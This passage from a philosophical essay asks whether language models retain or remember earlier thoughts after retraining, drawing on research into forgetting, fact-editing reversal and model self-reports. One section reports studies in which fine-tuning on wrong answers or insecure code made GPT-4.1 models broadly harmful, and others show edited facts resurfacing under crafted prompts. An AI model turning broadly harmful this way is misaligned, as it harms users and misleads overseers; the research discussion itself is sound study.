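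Without such a state, the model cannot meet the third condition, that the state gets its content from its causal link with the thought. When a user shows the retrained model its old sentence, the model interprets the words afresh, as Oscar did with his diary. It may still meet the fourth condition, since it can write about the curly plant under the name "endive". But it fails the fifth, because no stored state has inherited whatever warrant the original judgment had.

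A system that writes to its own memory during use could meet the second condition, because the copy that wrote the sentence would then differ from the idle one. But the content it stores also matters. An entry that makes "bitter" more probable after "chicory" helps predict later text, but it does not represent the fact that the model had a thought about chicory. Similarly, training on a log can make a sentence more probable without marking it as the model's own.

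Weights preserve standing beliefs much better than particular past thoughts. The model learned from American cookery writers to associate chicory with bitterness and curly leaves, and its weights held this association long before anyone asked about salad. If retraining leaves the association intact, the model keeps the belief and any warrant it got from those writers. Burge makes the same claim about beliefs that people retain. But Oscar could believe all his life that water is wet without knowing that he was thinking so at the bus stop. From the belief alone, he could infer only that he would probably have agreed if someone had raised the subject.

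### Does retraining erase old knowledge or hide it?

A model's standing beliefs do not always survive retraining. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reports that when a model began fine-tuning on facts about new people, its performance on the old facts collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new people. The paper describes the old knowledge as erased, although mixing some old facts into the training partly restored it.

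Palit and colleagues found that a similar collapse can partly reverse. They trained a small model on invented biographies of two groups, A and B, that had no answers (cities, employers and so on) in common. They then trained it only on new people whose answers came from group B's set. Recall of the group A facts collapsed, partly returned, and then slowly declined. The model never saw group A again, so it could not have relearned those facts, and they must have survived the collapse.

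The collapse happened because all the new answers lay in one region of the vocabulary. Early training on them shifted the model's internal states for every fact in the same direction, towards that region. This made the A answers hard to produce but preserved the differences between A facts. Once the model had learned the new facts individually, the shared shift became a hindrance, and further training removed it. When the researchers subtracted the shift themselves, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained.

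They also tested OLMo 2 1B, a language model that had learned its facts from ordinary text. Its recall of old facts fell when they taught it new ones. Recall recovered if the new facts were arbitrary and about invented people, but not if they were about real products and their makers. In both cases, removing a single direction from the change to each weight matrix restored most of the lost facts, but the model lost some of the new ones. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect.

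The slow decline looks more like real erasure. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied it in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*. They trained models on an artificial language, deleted half of its grammatical rules, and continued the training on sentences that used only the other half. The models soon almost stopped producing the deleted constructions, but they could still interpret them, and when one appeared in the context they treated it as equivalent to its surviving synonyms. This ability faded only after orders of magnitude more training.

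Halving the learning rate, which sets the size of each nudge to the weights, roughly doubled the time before the models stopped using a construction but quadrupled the time before they stopped understanding it. Luo and colleagues attribute the loss of understanding, which came later, to random drift that builds up in the weights. They found a similar gap between the two kinds of forgetting in a model that learned two languages and was then trained on only one.

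If retraining on British text works like this, the chicory model may soon stop using "chicory" for the curly plant but still understand the American use in a recipe that mentions zucchini. This would be cohabitation, perhaps followed much later by displacement. But none of these experiments involved a word whose reference changed, and such a word may behave differently. In Palit and colleagues' simplified model, each old fact drifts towards the answers of the new facts whose keys most resemble its own. Because British and American statements about chicory share the word, the chicory model's old beliefs about chicory may be among the first to be lost, while its beliefs about baseball are only hidden.

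O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, taught a small Qwen model twenty invented facts one at a time, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when it gets cold. The model ended up answering 1 per cent of questions about the earlier facts correctly when they taught each fact by repeating the same statement, and 46 per cent when they used varied examples. In a follow-up experiment, whether an old fact survived depended on how they taught the later facts, and hardly at all on how they had taught the old one.

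In 54 cases, the model failed every question about a fact it had been taught by repetition. Even then, a statement of the fact typically kept 69 per cent of the log-probability it had gained from training. Most of the model's wrong answers contained content from a fact it had learned later. O'Neill and colleagues say this does not show that anyone could recover the forgotten facts. A person who finds a statement vaguely familiar may likewise be unable to produce it.

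### Does recoverable information count as memory?

Researchers can also change one fact on purpose. Two common methods, ROME and MEMIT, calculate a change to a few layers of weights so that the model completes, for example, "Marie Curie discovered" with "krypton" instead of "radium". In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) looked for traces of the original facts. They trained a mask, which switches off some of the weights in an edited layer, to reverse many edits at once, then tested it on edits it had not been trained on.

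Across three models and both methods, the mask switched off between 4.5 and 15.3 per cent of the weights in the layer. It made the original answer more probable than the edited one for 68 to 82 per cent of the new edits. Without the mask, the figure was at most about 7 per cent. The researchers had not trained the mask on these facts, so the original answers must have come from the remaining weights. They conclude that an edit writes an amplified signal that draws the attention of later layers away from the old fact.

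*Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) reports that edited models can revert to their original answers when given carefully constructed prompts. *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (2026) introduces MEMENTO, a method that searches for pre-edit knowledge by varying the prompt without changing the weights.

Whether this is memory depends partly on how the information comes back. If the model can give the answer in response to a prompt that does not contain it, the model is like Dokic's person with a name on the tip of their tongue, who has not lost the name. If the company has to teach the model the fact again, the model is relearning it. The mask falls between these cases, and is like surgery that relieves pressure on a patient's brain. The surgery may restore a memory that was there all along, but the patient could not use it before, and few people would say that she knew it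 then.

Hidden facts are therefore counterexamples to M1 in the narrow sense of "forget", provided the model knew them to begin with. The model has lost no stored information, but it cannot answer the question.

The editing experiments cannot show whether a memory's content has changed. "Radium" refers to the same element before and after the edit, so a recovered "radium" shows only that the model kept the association. To test that, we need a word like "chicory", whose reference changes while the model keeps using it.

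### What retrained models report about themselves

The memory argument is about knowledge of one's own thoughts, so retrained models' statements about themselves are more relevant than their statements about radium. In an early experiment, reported in *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-4o to predict features of its own answers, such as the second letter of the word it would give. They then changed its behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without training it to predict the new behaviour. On questions where its answers had changed, its predictions matched the new answer 35.4 per cent of the time and the old one 21.7 per cent.

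Binder and colleagues suggest that the model works out what it would answer and then identifies the feature in that answer. This is a little like Burge's self-verifying judgments, because the report is built from the answer it describes, although these reports are often wrong. A model that works this way has to use its present weights to work out the answer, so it describes its present self and has no way to find out what the old weights would have produced.

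Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, retrained GPT-4.1 models twice. Training on wrong trivia answers or insecure code made the models broadly harmful, and training on correct versions then undid, on average, less than half of the increase in harmfulness. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' average rating of their own misalignment rose from 0.04 to 0.53, then fell to 0.19. The ratings roughly followed the changes in behaviour, though after the second retraining the smaller trivia models rated themselves much less harmful than they still were. The questions were about what the models are like now, so a lower rating doesn't show that a model has forgotten what it was like before.

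A model's reports about itself can also lag behind a change in its behavior. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained a Qwen model to choose products on behalf of fictional characters with randomly generated preferences, but never to describe those preferences. Early in training, the model's choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended preferences, but its descriptions of the preferences correlated at only 0.25 with its choices. Later, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. The model therefore acted on the preferences before it could describe them well. Someone could easily mistake a lagging report for a memory of how the model used to choose.

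The most direct evidence about outdated reports comes from *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026). Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of their own behaviour, including how readily they agreed with things, and tested them on categories left out of the training. The models became much better at predicting themselves, but the training also changed their behaviour, so a prediction could fit a model's earlier behaviour better than its new behaviour. After training, Qwen's predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with its earlier behaviour and 0.85 with its new behaviour. In the paper's table, Llama's predictions fit its new behaviour better, at 0.93 against 0.74, although Blandfort and Pawar use Llama, which changed most, as their example of a model that partly describes what it used to be.

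When such a report fits the earlier model, it is better described as out of date than as a memory. The earlier behaviour helped cause it, but through records that the researchers compiled and trained the model on. Similarly, a man may believe he is shy because his parents told him so when he was six. If he has since become outgoing, his belief accurately describes him as a child, but he holds it about himself now. Faria's Mary kept her belief about Nixon by putting it in the past tense. The model has not made that adjustment, and nothing in its training indicated that it needed to.

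Blandfort and Pawar tentatively suggest that a model's tendency to agree, which is a pattern across many situations, exists in the weights only as the tendency itself. On their account, training can add a separate belief about how often the model agrees, but the tendency contains no record of its own strength. If so, the weights hold no record of how strong the tendency was before retraining changed it, which makes real memory of past tendencies even less likely. When Blandfort and Pawar instead used the same kind of training as Binder and colleagues, Llama's accuracy at predicting single answers rose from 46 to 74 per cent, but its descriptions of its general tendencies hardly improved.

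A retrained model that correctly describes its former self may only be making a good guess about AI systems, so even an accurate report about the past would need a control. In Blandfort and Pawar's tests, the models' descriptions of themselves had almost no correlation with their behaviour (0.04) before any special training. The correlation rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test questions, but their answers about capable AI agents in general predicted their behaviour just as well.

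### A test for the chicory model

The two copies of the American model could be used to look for memory of a particular thought. Suppose they belong to a system that writes to a lasting memory during use. One copy writes "chicory is bitter" and the other does not. The company retrains both on British text, shows each the sentence without context clues, and asks what plant it was about. The curly and pale plants look different, so a description will usually show which one the model means.

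| The copy that wrote the sentence | The idle copy | What the result favours |
|---|---|---|
| Describes the curly plant | Describes the pale plant | Origin-fixed content |
| Recognises the thought as its own, but describes the pale plant | Describes the pale plant and does not recognise the thought | Recall-fixed content |
| Responds just as the idle copy does | Describes either plant | Neither, because the model has no memory of the thought |

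An ordinary model will give the result in the last row, since both copies have the same weights. If the answer also changes when the user writes "color" instead of "colour", the model is probably just guessing which variety of English the sentence is in.

The other two results would be evidence but not proof. A description shows what information the model connects with the sentence, but that need not settle what the sentence is about. Luke's belief, for example, was about Peano even though it was true only of Gödel. A defender of recall-fixed content could say that the copy in the first row is thinking of the pale plant and has a false belief about its leaves. A defender of origin-fixed content could say that the copy in the second row had stored only the words and interpreted them again as a British writer would. To answer these objections, researchers would have to look inside the system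 to find out whether, at t1, it had stored anything about the plant besides its name.

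## Can saved text or conversation history preserve a model's earlier thoughts?

An ordinary model's weights keep no record of its writing "chicory is bitter", but the system around the model may save the sentence. People who forget what they were thinking can sometimes look it up in a letter or diary. Similarly, a retrained model could look back at the old model's saved activations, the text of the conversation, or notes in a separate store.

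### What each record contains

Activations are the numbers a network computes while it processes text. For each token in the context, the layers of a typical model compute "keys" and "values", which the model uses to find and read information about that token later. Recomputing them every time the model adds a word would be slow, so the system saves them in a key-value cache. By the time the model writes "bitter", the cache holds the keys and values it computed for "chicory".

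A model's cache can hold information that is no longer in the visible text. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Positions Are Not Facts*, gave models short histories to read. One history said that Mike Mignola, who works for Dark Horse Comics, created the character Abe Sapien, and an update then changed the creator to Andrew Stanton of Pixar. The researchers hid the old record of the creator and asked who had employed the creator according to the earlier records. A small Qwen model still answered 74 per cent of such questions correctly, partly because it had processed the later text while it could see the old record. When the researchers recomputed the activations for the later text with the old record hidden, the model's score fell to 33 per cent.

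Conversation text is a simpler case, because the system puts the same tokens back into the context at each turn and can rebuild the cache from them. The activations depend only on the tokens and the weights, so if an idle copy of the American model reads the transcript, it ends up with the same cache, apart from rounding errors, as the copy that took part. Anyone who counts the cache as memory must then say, oddly, that only one of the two copies remembers the conversation, although they are alike inside. Externalists can accept this, as they accept a similar difference between Oscar and his double.

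A model can also receive saved notes through a search of a separate store. Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025), in *ChatGPT, extended*, describe Digital Andy, a system that answers questions using the works of the philosopher Andy Clark, a co-author of the paper. They cut 58 of Clark's publications into passages, and a separate model turned each passage into a list of 1,536 numbers, with similar lists for passages with similar meanings. When a user asks a question, the system converts it the same way, finds the closest passages and adds them to the prompt. The model's weights don't change, and the same store works with newer models. A company could also store a model's past conversations this way.

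Searching such a store after a switch could return notes about the wrong thing. Suppose a British user asks the retrained model what it used to think about endive, meaning the curly plant. The search will tend to favour old notes that contain the word "endive", in which the American model was writing about the pale plant.

### When new weights read old activations

Different weights produce different keys and values for the same text, so an old cache generally doesn't fit a new model. Shi, Zheng and Lou (2026) write in *KVShareArena* that standard caching works only if the model and all the preceding text are unchanged. When they combined caches of separate documents without any repair, every score was lower if another version of the model had produced the caches. *CacheReforge* (2026) proposes a way to decide how much of an outdated cache a model has to recompute when its add-on weights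 keep changing.

Models can read their predecessors' caches much better after some updates than after others. Tao, Jin and Zhao (2026), in *Can KV Cache Be Reused Across Model Updates?*, let updated models read these caches directly. They filled the context with thousands of arbitrary pairs of tokens, then gave the model one member of a pair and asked for the other. With 32,000 tokens of context, an updated DeepSeek model using its predecessor's cache lost only 0.5 per cent of the answers it got right with its own, while an updated Qwen model lost 78 per cent.

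The old caches also carried over more than the words. The base version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has not been trained to follow instructions, usually restated the question and scored zero. When Tao and colleagues gave it the cache that the trained version had computed from the same prompt, it answered 91 per cent of the questions correctly with 2,000 tokens of context, although its weights and the text had not changed. The cache had apparently passed on the trained version's processing of the instruction to return only the answer. In another test, an updated model was asked where a man's father had died. With its own cache it answered Washington, which the documents connected with the father, but with the old cache it answered St. Louis, which they connected with the son.

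Cached activations are therefore the closest thing a model has to preservative memory, which carries a thought's content and warrant forward without new evidence. If the American model's activations for "chicory" encode something about curly leaves, the retrained model might pick this up without interpreting the word again. Researchers could test this by asking the retrained model to describe the plant twice, once after reading the old sentence as text and once after receiving the old cache. If it described pale leaves the first time and curly ones the second, the old interpretation would probably have survived. None of the experiments discussed above used a word whose reference had changed, so they don't show whether the old interpretation would survive.

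### Is a transcript more than a diary?

Systems normally discard old caches when the weights change, so in practice a retrained model has to rely on text. The text is unchanged, but the model reads it with its new weights, much as Oscar read his diary on Twin Earth. The transcript can be very good evidence of what the old model thought, but the retrained model still has to work out what the words meant.

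Some philosophers think human memory works like a diary. On this view, which Barnett (2015) calls the diary model in *Is memory merely testimony from one's former self?*, memory gives people evidence about their earlier states of mind, as another person's testimony gives evidence about that person's. Barnett rejects the model, arguing that memory and a diary differ in what they justify because they have different psychological roles. In his example, a detective concludes from clues that Professor Plum committed the murder, and later tells the chief of police without recalling the clues. The chief has to decide whether to trust the detective, but the detective doesn't normally have to decide whether to trust himself, because he has gone on believing that Plum did it. A retrained model that finds an old conclusion in a transcript is more like the chief than the detective.

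As long as a model's weights stay the same, it processes a line it wrote earlier just as it did when it wrote it. This is a reply to the objection that a model is always in the chief's position, even before any retraining, because it receives every word it writes as input for the next one. According to the objection, if text is only evidence, a model that has just written a long proof has only evidence for its first line. The comparison with a diary becomes serious when the weights change, because the model may then interpret the same words differently.

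Diaries also leave things out, and a model's written reasoning can likewise omit the thinking that produced its answer.

### Burge on understanding what other people say

Burge gave a reason to think text can do more than this. In the 1993 paper that introduced preservative memory, he argued that communication can preserve content too. He compared hearing someone's words to looking at a diagram in geometry. The diagram may help a student grasp a theorem, but seeing it is not part of her justification for believing the theorem. Similarly, people have to hear words to understand them, but Burge thought they could then rely on what they had understood without inferring anything from the sounds.

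Christensen and Kornblith answer in *Testimony, Memory and the Limits of the A Priori* that the two cases differ. The student would be no less justified if the idea for a proof of Pythagoras's theorem had popped into her head. But when Mary tells Ben that there is a stop sign on the corner, his justification depends on her having said so. He would lose that justification if he learned that he had hallucinated her voice. They also compare being told that it is three o'clock with reading the time from a clock. Either way, Ben perceives something that represents the time by convention, and nobody thinks that reading a clock gives people a priori knowledge of the time.

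Graham (2018), in *Testimony and the Scope of the Apriori*, reports that by 2011 Burge no longer thought testimony could give people an a priori warrant, but this change doesn't affect Burge's point about content. A hearer who relies on perception can still end up with exactly the thought the speaker expressed. So a retrained model might recover the content of its old thought from a transcript, even if its warrant for believing it once had that thought came partly from reading.

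A model that rereads its own words after a switch might not recover the right content. Graham explains that Burge distinguishes two abilities involved in understanding language. Comprehension covers words such as common nouns and verbs, which people understand quickly and without inference. Interpretation covers pronouns, proper names, irony and anything else that requires knowledge of the context. Comprehension should be enough for a common noun like "chicory", but it is reliable only in normal circumstances, and the model's circumstances after a switch are not normal. On the displacement account, the model's quick understanding of "chicory" is that it means the pale plant. To get the right plant, the model has to treat the word as if it depended on context and find out who wrote it and when.

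In *Is verbal communication a purely preservative process?* (1998), Bezuidenhout raised a different objection to Burge's comparison, arguing that neither communication nor the memory involved in deduction is purely preservative. In conversation, for example, if a guest says "I've eaten" when you offer dinner, you have to work out that she means this evening. But if Bezuidenhout is right about memory as well, her objection doesn't make transcripts any worse than memories. Both would need some reconstruction, and we would have to ask which of them still lets us recover the original content.

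A retrained model could perhaps recover the old content by deferring to its source, as Luke did when he repeated the name "Peano". It could say that it meant chicory in whatever sense the old sentence used the word. It would then be talking about the curly plant, even if it would describe the leaves of the pale one. This answer is true but not very informative. Someone who has forgotten all their Finnish and finds a Finnish sentence in an old notebook can truly say that they once thought whatever it says. Unlike that person, the chicory model can still think about the plant, which it now calls "endive", but it doesn't know that this is the plant it meant.

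### Otto's notebook

So far we have treated a transcript as something outside the model that it consults. But a record outside the head might still be part of someone's memory. Carter and Kallestrup, in *Extended Cognition and Propositional Memory*, discuss a well-known example that Andy Clark and David Chalmers published in 1998. Inga remembers things in the ordinary way. Otto has Alzheimer's disease, so he writes down what he learns in a notebook that he always carries, and looks things up when he needs them. Clark and Chalmers argue that if we would count a process as part of someone's thinking when it happened in their head, we should also count it when it happens elsewhere. Otto's notebook does for him what Inga's brain does for her, so they conclude that it is part of his mind. (This is a different kind of externalism from Burge's, because it is about where thinking takes place and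 not about what determines its content.)

Carter and Kallestrup think that the standard conditions on remembering are a problem for the claim that Otto remembers. One condition is that the person's present state must have the right kind of causal connection to the original one, because otherwise they are relearning. In one of their examples, Memo once knew the names of everyone in his primary school class, but bought a yearbook so that he wouldn't have to keep them in his head. When he happens to open it years later and reads the names, he isn't remembering them. In another, Joggo suddenly can't produce his computer password, but recognises it at once when the helpdesk tells him what it is. He does remember it, because hearing it revived something he had kept.

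An ordinary retrained model that reads its old transcript looks like Memo, because nothing in its weights lets it recognise the particular thought. A defender of Otto could answer that the transcript is itself what the system has kept. We can't reject this just because the transcript is outside the model. As Carter and Kallestrup point out, requiring the whole causal chain to stay inside the body would exclude Otto from the start. If the memory argument is about the deployed system, that system includes its stored records anyway. Smart and colleagues concluded that Digital Andy does not count as an extended system, even though Clark was one of them. But Digital Andy consults a philosopher's publications, and a system that consults its own past conversations is closer to Otto.

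Even if the store is part of the system's memory, the switch still causes a problem. If Otto moved to Twin Earth and, ten years later, read an old note about water, he would take it to be about twater, whether or not the notebook was part of his mind. The same would happen if the sentence were written inside his skull and he had to read it there. A transcript doesn't preserve content because the retrained model has to interpret it again, and storing the transcript inside the model wouldn't change that.

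### Three versions of the same transcript

How much the retrained model can find out depends on what the company saved with the sentence. Suppose a user asks which plant "chicory is bitter" was about, and the model finds one of three records.

| Record | What the retrained model can learn from it | What it still depends on |
|---|---|---|
| The bare sentence | That someone wrote these words in an earlier conversation | A guess about which variety of English the sentence is in |
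| The sentence with a date and the version of the model that wrote it | That an earlier version of itself wrote it, probably about the curly plant | Knowing that the earlier version learned from American text |
| The sentence with a note that "chicory" here means the curly-leaved plant that British shops call endive | Which plant the sentence was about | The note being correct, and its words keeping their meanings |

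A longer bare transcript might contain clues, such as a mention of zucchini. Without such clues, the retrained model can quote its old words perfectly and still be wrong about what they meant. The date and version let the model look for the right interpretation, as a postmark would for someone reading an old letter, even though they contain no information about plants. The model's conclusion then depends on an inference about its own history.

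Retraining could also change the meaning of the words in the definition, so a photograph or the Latin name *Cichorium endivia* would be safer than "endive". Externalism raises a deeper problem because it allows people to think about something that they define wrongly. Before he saw his doctor, Burge's patient might have written in his diary that arthritis is an ailment of the joints and thighs, which would have misdescribed what he was thinking about. Even an accurate definition may fail to distinguish the right thing from its look-alike. In 1750, the best possible description of water would have fitted twater equally well. Chicory is an easier case because the two plants look different.

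With a good definition, the retrained model can say that the sentence was about the curly plant and not the pale one. This is comparative knowledge, which preservative memory would not give Oscar. A person with a vivid memory but no records may be less able to tell which plant a sentence was about than a stranger with a well-labelled archive.

### Can models recognise their own words?

If a model could recognise its own earlier text, it would not need a label showing who wrote it. The evidence that models can do this is mixed. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) lists several studies in which models recognised text they had written, including one where a small Llama model succeeded across a range of tasks but the base model did poorly. *Know Thyself?* (2025) reports much worse results from a test with ten models. When asked whether they had written a text, most scored below a baseline of 90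 per cent, which is what a model would score by always saying no if each model wrote an equal share of the texts. They were also close to chance at picking the author from the ten.

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether models notice when someone else has written part of their side of a conversation. They asked everyday questions, such as whether the model preferred indie games or blockbusters, and kept those it answered consistently. They then inserted text arguing for the opposite answer into the model's own turn, and asked whether any of its earlier text had come from someone else. Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9 and 35 per cent of the insertions, depending on where they were, and never reported an insertion when there was none. With the strongest prompting, it detected 95 per cent of insertions into its reasoning. In a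 separate test on 2,772 items, Claude Opus 4.6 did best, scoring 0.80 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But when the researchers only asked models to continue a conversation, the models almost never mentioned that someone had replaced one of their turns.

Some of these successes depended on superficial clues. Anthropic's models detected inserted reasoning much more often when another model had rephrased it, and some models picked up on hidden formatting tags. On records of coding tasks, Opus 4.6 labelled nearly everything as not its own, including most of its own successful work. People can also recognise their own writing by its style without remembering writing it, as when someone recognises their handwriting on an old shopping list.

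The recognition would count as memory only if it came from something the model had kept. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey describes two ways a model might tell whether it meant to say a word that someone had forced into its reply. It could reread the conversation and work out what it would have said, which is like reading a diary and judging whether it sounds like you. Or it could consult an intention it had computed earlier, which is closer to remembering.

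G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked for a stored intention in Llama 3.1 70B. They asked the model to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, and sometimes inserted an opening about haggis into its answer. When asked afterwards, the model tended to report that someone else had started the answer. The researchers then replaced the cached activations for the user's question with those from a prompt that had asked for haggis, and the model became much less likely to report the insertion. Across five topics, the probability of reporting an insertion was between 0.56 and 0.99 before the replacement. Afterwards, it fell below 0.01 for four topics and to 0.16 for the fifth. The effect occurred even when they replaced the activations after the model had finished its answer.

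G. and Lindsey take this to show that the model compares its output with an intention stored in the cache. The experiment shows that the model's report depends on cached activations, but those activations also represent the user's question. If the model had worked out afresh what it would say, the replacement would have had the same effect, because the model would have been working from a question about haggis. Their other results give some independent support for a stored plan. For example, the model usually settled on a topic before it wrote its first word, and the version without later training did this far less often.

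None of these experiments tested whether a model recognises its own text after retraining. It may well do worse, since G. and Lindsey found that trained models are much less uncertain about the next word when reading text they wrote themselves. Once the company has retrained the chicory model on British text, the model's old American sentences may be less predictable to it, and it may be more likely to identify a British cookery writer's sentence as its own. Even if it did recognise "chicory is bitter" as its own, it would learn only who wrote the sentence, not which plant the sentence was about.
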